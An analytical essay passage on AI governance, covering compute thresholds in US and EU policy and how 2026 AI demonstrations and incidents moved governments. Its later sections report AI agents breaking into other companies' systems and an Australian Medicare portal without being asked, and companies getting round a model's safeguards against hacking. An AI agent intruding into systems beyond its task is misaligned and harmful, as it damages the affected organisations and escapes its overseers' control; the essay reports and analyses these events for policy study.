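Officials can control the inputs that lower a model's loss, though they can do little with a forecast of the loss itself. Customs officers can count chips, and a company can report how many operations it used in a training run. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal duty or restriction applies. From 2022 onward, American and European officials wrote counts of chips and operations into policy.

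| Instrument | What officials count | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Final report of the National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Nothing | Advisory; the commission closed in October 2021 |
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | The speed of each chip | In force, with many amendments |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
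| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 training operations | In force; duties for the largest models began in August 2025 |
| US National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Nothing | Not publicly revoked by the end of 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chips sent to each country, and 10^26 training operations | Never enforced, but still on the books in May 2026 |

### Chip controls before ChatGPT

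The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its final report that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. They also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. Their argument had little to do with scaling. They listed hardware as one of several ingredients of AI and considered talent the most essential.

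In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send advanced chips and the equipment for making them to China. BIS later explained in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) that it had concluded China could use the chips to modernise its military, design weapons and watch its citizens, and that even small quantities were dangerous. A scaling argument would have concerned large quantities, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

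The controls, which came eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, show that a government could take serious action over AI before the public had seen much of it. But the motive was rivalry with China's armed forces, and scaling curves played a small part at most.

BIS set the controls' main limit at 4,800, measured by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just over the limit. At first the controls covered only chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections until BIS rewrote the rule a year later.

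### The reporting threshold of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), moved the count from chips to models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that meets all of these conditions:

- it learned from broad data, generally without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
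- it is useful in a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

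Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and what they found when they tried to make the model misbehave. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, fast enough in theory to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

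The definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The 10^26 criterion rested on a scaling argument more than anything before it. In mid-2024, Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no deployed model met it. The government had imposed a duty on models that it expected companies to build. But it did so seven months after the release of GPT-4, so officials may not have acted on scaling projections alone.

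Officials were willing to require reporting based on forecasts, but they wanted more evidence before imposing restrictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, studied whether to limit the release of open weights for dual-use foundation models. It found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor such models and keep open the option of restricting them later.

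### Working out a model's training compute

An engineer can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

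Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 3.6 times the European threshold but about a third of the American one. The company would have had to notify the European Commission but not the US government.

Regulators can check the answer against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, the planned run would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, or nine and a half weeks on 20,000 chips. Training runs get perhaps 40 percent of a chip's full speed, so about 24 weeks is more realistic. A cloud provider that rented out 20,000 A100s for only two weeks would know that its customer had not trained this model on them.

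Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what counts as training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens needs 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. If its developer then uses half as much computation again on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.17 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. The EU's lawmakers suggested counting all of this computation, along with any used to generate synthetic data.

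### The European threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

The European threshold is one-tenth of the American one. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the gap equals about 20 months of growth. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered the best models of 2023, while the American one would first apply to the next generation.

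The Act uses scaling as a basis for identifying which models deserve attention, but European officials did not get the idea from studying scaling trends. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The Act is mainly a product-safety law, and it exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

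### From a memorandum to a worldwide licence

American officials stated the scaling argument most plainly in the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating", and listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger training sets. Aschenbrenner had counted much the same inputs four months earlier, apart from the training sets. The officials conceded that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, and said only that AI "may" continue to become more powerful.

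Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI set no computing threshold. It told agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas, to design government computing centres with large models in mind, and to find weak points in the AI supply chain. The AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, was to lead testing of frontier models before release, but companies could decline to take part.

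The following month, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. It wanted long-term contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. This closely matched what Aschenbrenner had predicted in June. But the commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme. The commission had offered little argument that AGI was near or that a government programme was the best way to reach it.

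A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the diffusion rule, which made the scaling argument a basis for trade law. BIS observed that developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year and planned much larger clusters by the end of the decade. It inferred that it could control who trained the most advanced models by controlling large clusters. The rule dealt with large numbers of chips going almost anywhere, whereas earlier BIS rules had dealt with the danger of a few chips reaching a hostile army.

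The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained subject to the strict existing rules. Buyers elsewhere could buy small quantities freely and larger ones up to a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, or more if they agreed to security measures.

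BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, as *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains. Foreigners could still use such models over the internet, and open weights were exempt. According to the National Law Review, the threshold would rise with the computation used to train the most advanced open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting models weaker than those anyone can download.

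### The dispute over counting operations

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, while there is still time to improve security. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A company that evades a threshold by cutting computation, without improving its methods, gets a weaker model. The burden also falls on organisations that can afford it. On fairly optimistic assumptions, renting the chips for a final training run in 2024 cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26.

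They treat training compute as only a rough indicator of risk, because compute is related to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, and each link is imperfect. They therefore want regulators to use a threshold only as a first filter, and to decide what a developer must do by testing the model. The EU already does something similar with online platforms, which take on extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

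Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks the relationship between computation and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed an older one with 176 billion.

At Aschenbrenner's seven-month halving time, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in three years, well below even the European threshold. At 22 months, the slowest estimate, it would take about 3 × 10^25. A regulator who doesn't know which rate is right can't predict which models a threshold will cover when a law takes effect.

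Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress by the whole field, not evasion by one company, and that regulators can update the threshold. But they admit that it isn't obvious whether to lower it because methods are improving or raise it because more models are exceeding it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator with the staff to examine ten models a year could not keep up with either number, and lowering the threshold would add more models to examine.

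Computation spent after training is an even bigger problem for thresholds. Both sides cite research that found that letting a model reason step by step, use tools, or apply similar techniques can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker concludes that a threshold misses much of the risk. Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that regulators should count only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually took about 1 percent as much. That was reasonable when they wrote it, but it has become much harder to defend since reasoning models such as o1 appeared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can stay under a threshold by reusing existing models or by training a small model on a large one's outputs.

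Hooker also objects that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The lower threshold for biological models supports her objection. One protein model exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could probably avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

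Her alternative is a threshold that moves automatically to catch a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. The index is a good idea, but the fixed percentage has a serious flaw. It would catch the top few percent of models even in a year when all of them were harmless, and once the ability to help make a biological weapon became common, it would miss most of the models that had it.

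Heim and Koessler have the better case on the narrow question of what a government can measure before a model exists. Capability tests are more informative than compute thresholds, but they come too late to protect the training run. Hooker is right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and companies and the public should not take the fact that a model falls below it as evidence that the model is safe.

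### The reversals of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as CounselStack records. This ended the federal duty to report training runs after less than 15 months.

Companies were to start complying with the diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule and had told staff not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not dispute that more computation produces more capable models.

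BIS never completed the formal repeal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing it. By then the US had drafted and withdrawn another worldwide permit system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

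The older chip controls remained in force, with compromises. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which far exceeds the 2022 limit, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Enforcement was patchy. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tough controls, criticised the Commerce Department for waiting until May 2026 to clarify that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries needed a licence.

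In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had no compute threshold to repeal, and the institute continued to test models by agreement with the companies. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

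The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July. Most of it concerned building data centres, removing regulation and selling American AI abroad. It also called for the new centre to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and recommended exploring ways to verify the location of exported chips. It encouraged open-weight models and set no threshold.

In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department was to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, then train models on it to speed up research. The mission resembled what the congressional commission had wanted mostly in its rhetoric. It was not a race for AGI, it did not merge or move the leading companies, and the order that created it could not appropriate money.

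In September 2025 California brought back the 10^26 threshold in a law requiring developers of models above it to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law counted computing used in later training as well as pretraining. In December Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". Trump was opposing state reporting rules on the same national-security grounds that Biden had given for making companies report on their models.

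### Who had recognised what by the end of 2025

Export-control officials in Washington had clearly acted on AI as a national-security matter, administering binding rules for three years under presidents of both parties. The European Commission had too, if public safety counts as security, though its officials were enforcing a product law and not preparing for a contest between states.

AI was a White House priority under both Biden and Trump, but for different reasons. Biden addressed his memorandum to most of the cabinet and the heads of the intelligence agencies, and treated AI as both an advantage to secure and a danger to contain. Trump's staff gave the advantage at least as much weight. They still mentioned the dangers and funded some voluntary testing, but removed the main federal duties that Biden's concern about those dangers had led to.

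Congress was the slowest to act. It had created the commissions that issued the warnings, but by the end of 2025 it had neither funded an AGI project nor required developers to report or test frontier models. A new president could therefore quickly undo much of Biden's AI policy, including a computing threshold that rested only on an executive order. The EU's threshold survived 2025 because legislators had passed it into law.

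The scaling curves influenced the form of these policies more than the decision to adopt them. Officials who already feared China, or had just seen GPT-4, learned from specialists to measure computation. Even that influence may be fading. When the US government next defined a class of frontier models, in Executive Order 14409 of 2026, it used their skill at cyber operations as the test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

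## How demonstrations and incidents moved governments

The June 2026 order that made hacking skill the test for frontier models came eight weeks after Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws in software used by most of the world. The timing suggests that this one demonstration influenced officials more than years of scaling charts had, though the coming election and rivalry with China may also have influenced them. The administration's actions that year ranged from a private meeting with bankers to a binding order that shut down two models.

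### Focusing events, Sputnik and DeepSeek

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed what Congress worked on. In *After Disaster* (1997), he describes a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that does harm or points to worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

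The timing matters because officials and industries that learn of a problem first can settle on a reassuring description of it. If everyone learns at once, people who want change can use the event before their opponents are ready. Birkland calls such events "potential focusing events" because many disasters change nothing. Earthquakes tended to produce more policy than hurricanes, partly because earthquake specialists had organised and prepared proposals, much as Kingdon would expect.

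Most Americans took little notice of the Soviet missile test in August 1957, but after Sputnik's launch on 4 October, people with suitable radios could hear the satellite pass overhead. Sputnik hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could plausibly carry a warhead to Chicago. In July 1958 Congress created NASA, and in September it passed a law to fund science education. Sputnik also fed the mistaken belief in a missile gap, because it was good evidence of the power of Soviet rockets but not of their number.

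In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

The Sputnik comparison fits the shock of R1 better than it fits how governments responded. Several governments barred DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but the administration relented within months. It also dropped the diffusion rule in May, and Congress created no agency like NASA. R1 mostly hurt investors. Some people in Washington concluded from it that export controls had failed, and others that the controls should be tighter.

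Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days later in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's underlying model was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. If he was right, the product's appearance stunned investors even though they could have consulted the same curve. That favours the weak version of the scaling argument, in which only specialists find the curves persuasive.

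### Claude Mythos Preview and the bank meeting

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability at coding and reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues had described this dual-use problem a year earlier.

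Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic's researchers worried most that the model could combine separate flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic also said in its announcement that, at the current rate of progress, it expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, including some less committed to safety.

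On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, though his bank already had access to the model. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole financial system and that the meeting was separate from the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic.

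Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, and Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, a source told Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). These circumstances make the same-day response less impressive.

The meeting also produced no rules, written record or public statement. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* also points out that the banks could not check the grounds for the warning, because officials were passing on a company's private briefing about its own product. The article proposes that regulators give attendees a confidential written summary in future, which seems an easy improvement.

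Mythos was an unusual focusing event because nobody had suffered harm, the company chose the date, and officials heard before the public did. It was more like the MAUD report of 1941 than a hurricane, in that specialists brought officials a finding with an obvious next step. For Mythos, that step was to fix the software before someone else found the flaws.

### Independent tests and the charge of marketing

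Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon provided an outside check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where taking full control requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took full control in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never took full control.

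The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* recorded. Gary Marcus wrote that he felt "we were played" and judged the model only incrementally better than recent ones, as Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. The writer Cal Newport collected the technical objections. One researcher noted that the much-discussed attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common security features turned off. The head of Hugging Face, a company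 that hosts open models, reported that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis, according to Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone who gives a small model the faulty code has already done much of the hard work of finding it among millions of harmless lines. Marcus himself says that the open models succeeded in a simplified setting.

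The sceptics were closer to right about how unusual Mythos Preview was. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that model was publicly available by June. Altman's own company had thus matched the ability within about two months, which also makes the ability harder to dismiss as advertising.

Anthropic's motive is weak evidence against its warning, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Anthropic did gain publicity and the attention of officials. But Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that when the company proposed widening access from roughly 50 organisations to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials who thought the warning was a sales technique would be unlikely to want tighter limits than Anthropic did. The political accusation against Anthropic still outlasted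 the technical one. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was still accusing Amodei of using fear to win regulation that would favour Anthropic.

### The orders of June

The Trump administration began by scrapping Biden's testing requirements, but by May 2026 it was considering a formal government review of new models before release. The Week's *AI* lists the arrival of Mythos first among the administration's reasons.

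The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters, "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he wanted nothing to get in the way. Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had asked for mandatory tests rather than a voluntary review.

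Lee, Ramsden and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, concluded in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that the administration's permissive attitude to AI had prevailed despite Mythos. Trump signed a revised version of the executive order a week later. It asked companies for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

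The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly gives instructions to officials. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their own networks and form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to use a classified test to decide which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose whether to give the government early access. One clause rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money.

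Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

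Fable 5 was on general sale, with safeguards meant to block its hacking capabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any workaround. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. In both accounts a specific demonstration prompted the order, but they differ on whether it showed anything dangerous.

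The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia but applied it to all foreigners, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

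Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. The June directive is close to what Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of in May, when they wrote that a government without a settled process would improvise under pressure and overreach.

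The directive also made it harder to distinguish voluntary acts from binding ones. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's best models in an evening. Later reviews of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also legally voluntary but took place under similar pressure.

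### Agent incidents and the September accord

During the summer the public also learned that AI agents had broken into computer systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had hacked other companies. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

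In June, one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The three-month delay complicates the view that incidents prompt governments to act. The Medicare breach could not influence Australian policy until someone disclosed it. Unlike an oil spill, which is visible from the air, a break-in by an agent may be visible only in the records of the company that runs the agent. If disclosure is voluntary, companies partly decide which incidents become focusing events, and when.

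*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that by early August the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Plainly in response to the summer's incidents, they also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".

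Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Sacks treated it as sufficient.

On the same day, Trump signed a separate order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order changes the vocabulary but doesn't change anyone's duties. It will also make counting how often officials mention superintelligence a misleading measure of recognition, since a memo about an office chatbot may now include the term.

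In early October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is a real organisational change and a sign that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. But the task force can only make recommendations, which are due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

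### Attacks and broken codes in the autumn

Attacks by people using AI agents also became more frequent that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Observers suspect that attackers used AI in many of the Japanese cases, but the number of reports does not establish this.

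The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. These findings support both sides of the argument over whether AI is a "normal technology". Attackers adopted AI quickly, as critics of Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and the remedy was the ordinary resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

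Two separate discoveries about cryptography followed. On 30 November Anthropic published an unreleased Claude model's findings on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The findings included a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the new American standards.

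The other discovery worried officials more. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government before the public. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published three days later, named no algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

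The NSA had also asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in December 2026. The companies' statement announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when the French team published anyway.

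### Events and official acts by date

The table lists the events of 2026 beside the official acts that followed. It does not prove that each event caused the act next to it.

| Event | Official act | Delay | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Treasury meeting with bank chiefs, 7 April | Same day, after private briefings | None |
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | 56 days | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
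| Workaround for Fable 5's safeguards, reported by 12 June | Export-control directive, 12 June | Probably days | Binding on Anthropic until 30 June |
| Agent incidents, disclosed over the summer | White House accord, 29 September | Weeks to months | Voluntary |
| Agent incidents, disclosed over the summer | Task force, early October | Weeks to months | Advisory |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks from September | British report, 24 November; FBI warning, 5 December | Two to three months | Advice |
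| Weaknesses in current cryptography, reported privately | NSA's call to speed up the switch, 2 December | Unknown | Advice, plus a reported request to pause research |

Only the June directive stopped a company from offering a model, and it lasted less than three weeks. It was also among the quickest responses, because Commerce already had a legal tool it could stretch to cover the case, just as Eisenhower already had missile programmes to expand in 1958. The voluntary review and the accord took longer because officials had to negotiate something new, and they made concessions that left both measures much weaker.

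Congress created NASA almost ten months after Sputnik. The same interval after Mythos Preview ends in February 2027, so it is too early to say that the American response will be smaller than the response to Sputnik. Aschenbrenner forecast a reaction that would be late, clumsy and enormous. By December, Washington's response had been clumsy, but neither late nor enormous.

### Whether the curves predicted the shock

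Forecasters correctly expected AI to get better at hacking but underestimated how quickly it would. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete, with 80 percent reliability, cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks would take 4.9 more doublings. By a rough calculation, models would have reached that level around the start of 2029 at the November rate, or in about August 2027 at the February rate. But by spring 2026 Mythos Preview was already completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time.

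The calculation probably exaggerates the surprise, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the most capable model at hacking at the time and six tasks are a very small sample. AISI also warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. The charts were a sound reason to expect trouble, but an official who had relied on the curve for timing would still have been unprepared in April.

Trump's officials hardly mentioned trends when they explained what they were doing. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, cited the risks of one model when he defended the bank meeting. The June order refers to capabilities that "evolve" but cites no scaling data and names no incident or model. Biden's officials, by contrast, had listed the drivers of progress in their 2024 memorandum. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the task force, did bring up the pace of change, but as a reason for delay, arguing that fixed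 rules could quickly become obsolete (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

### China, the election and the timing

Rivalry with China explains how little the administration asked of companies better than it explains the timing, since the rivalry was as intense in January as in June. Trump gave the rivalry as his reason for calling off the May signing, and Kupor said of the task force's work that "we need to win". Fear of China also made officials more eager to use AI than to restrain it. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on classified networks, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

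Domestic politics could explain some of the acts but not others. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when Republicans were under pressure over data centres and polls showed wide distrust of AI companies. He held it up before reporters on the White House driveway, with the executives standing behind him. Much the same would be expected from a politician who wanted credit for acting on AI while placing little burden on companies whose leaders fund his allies.

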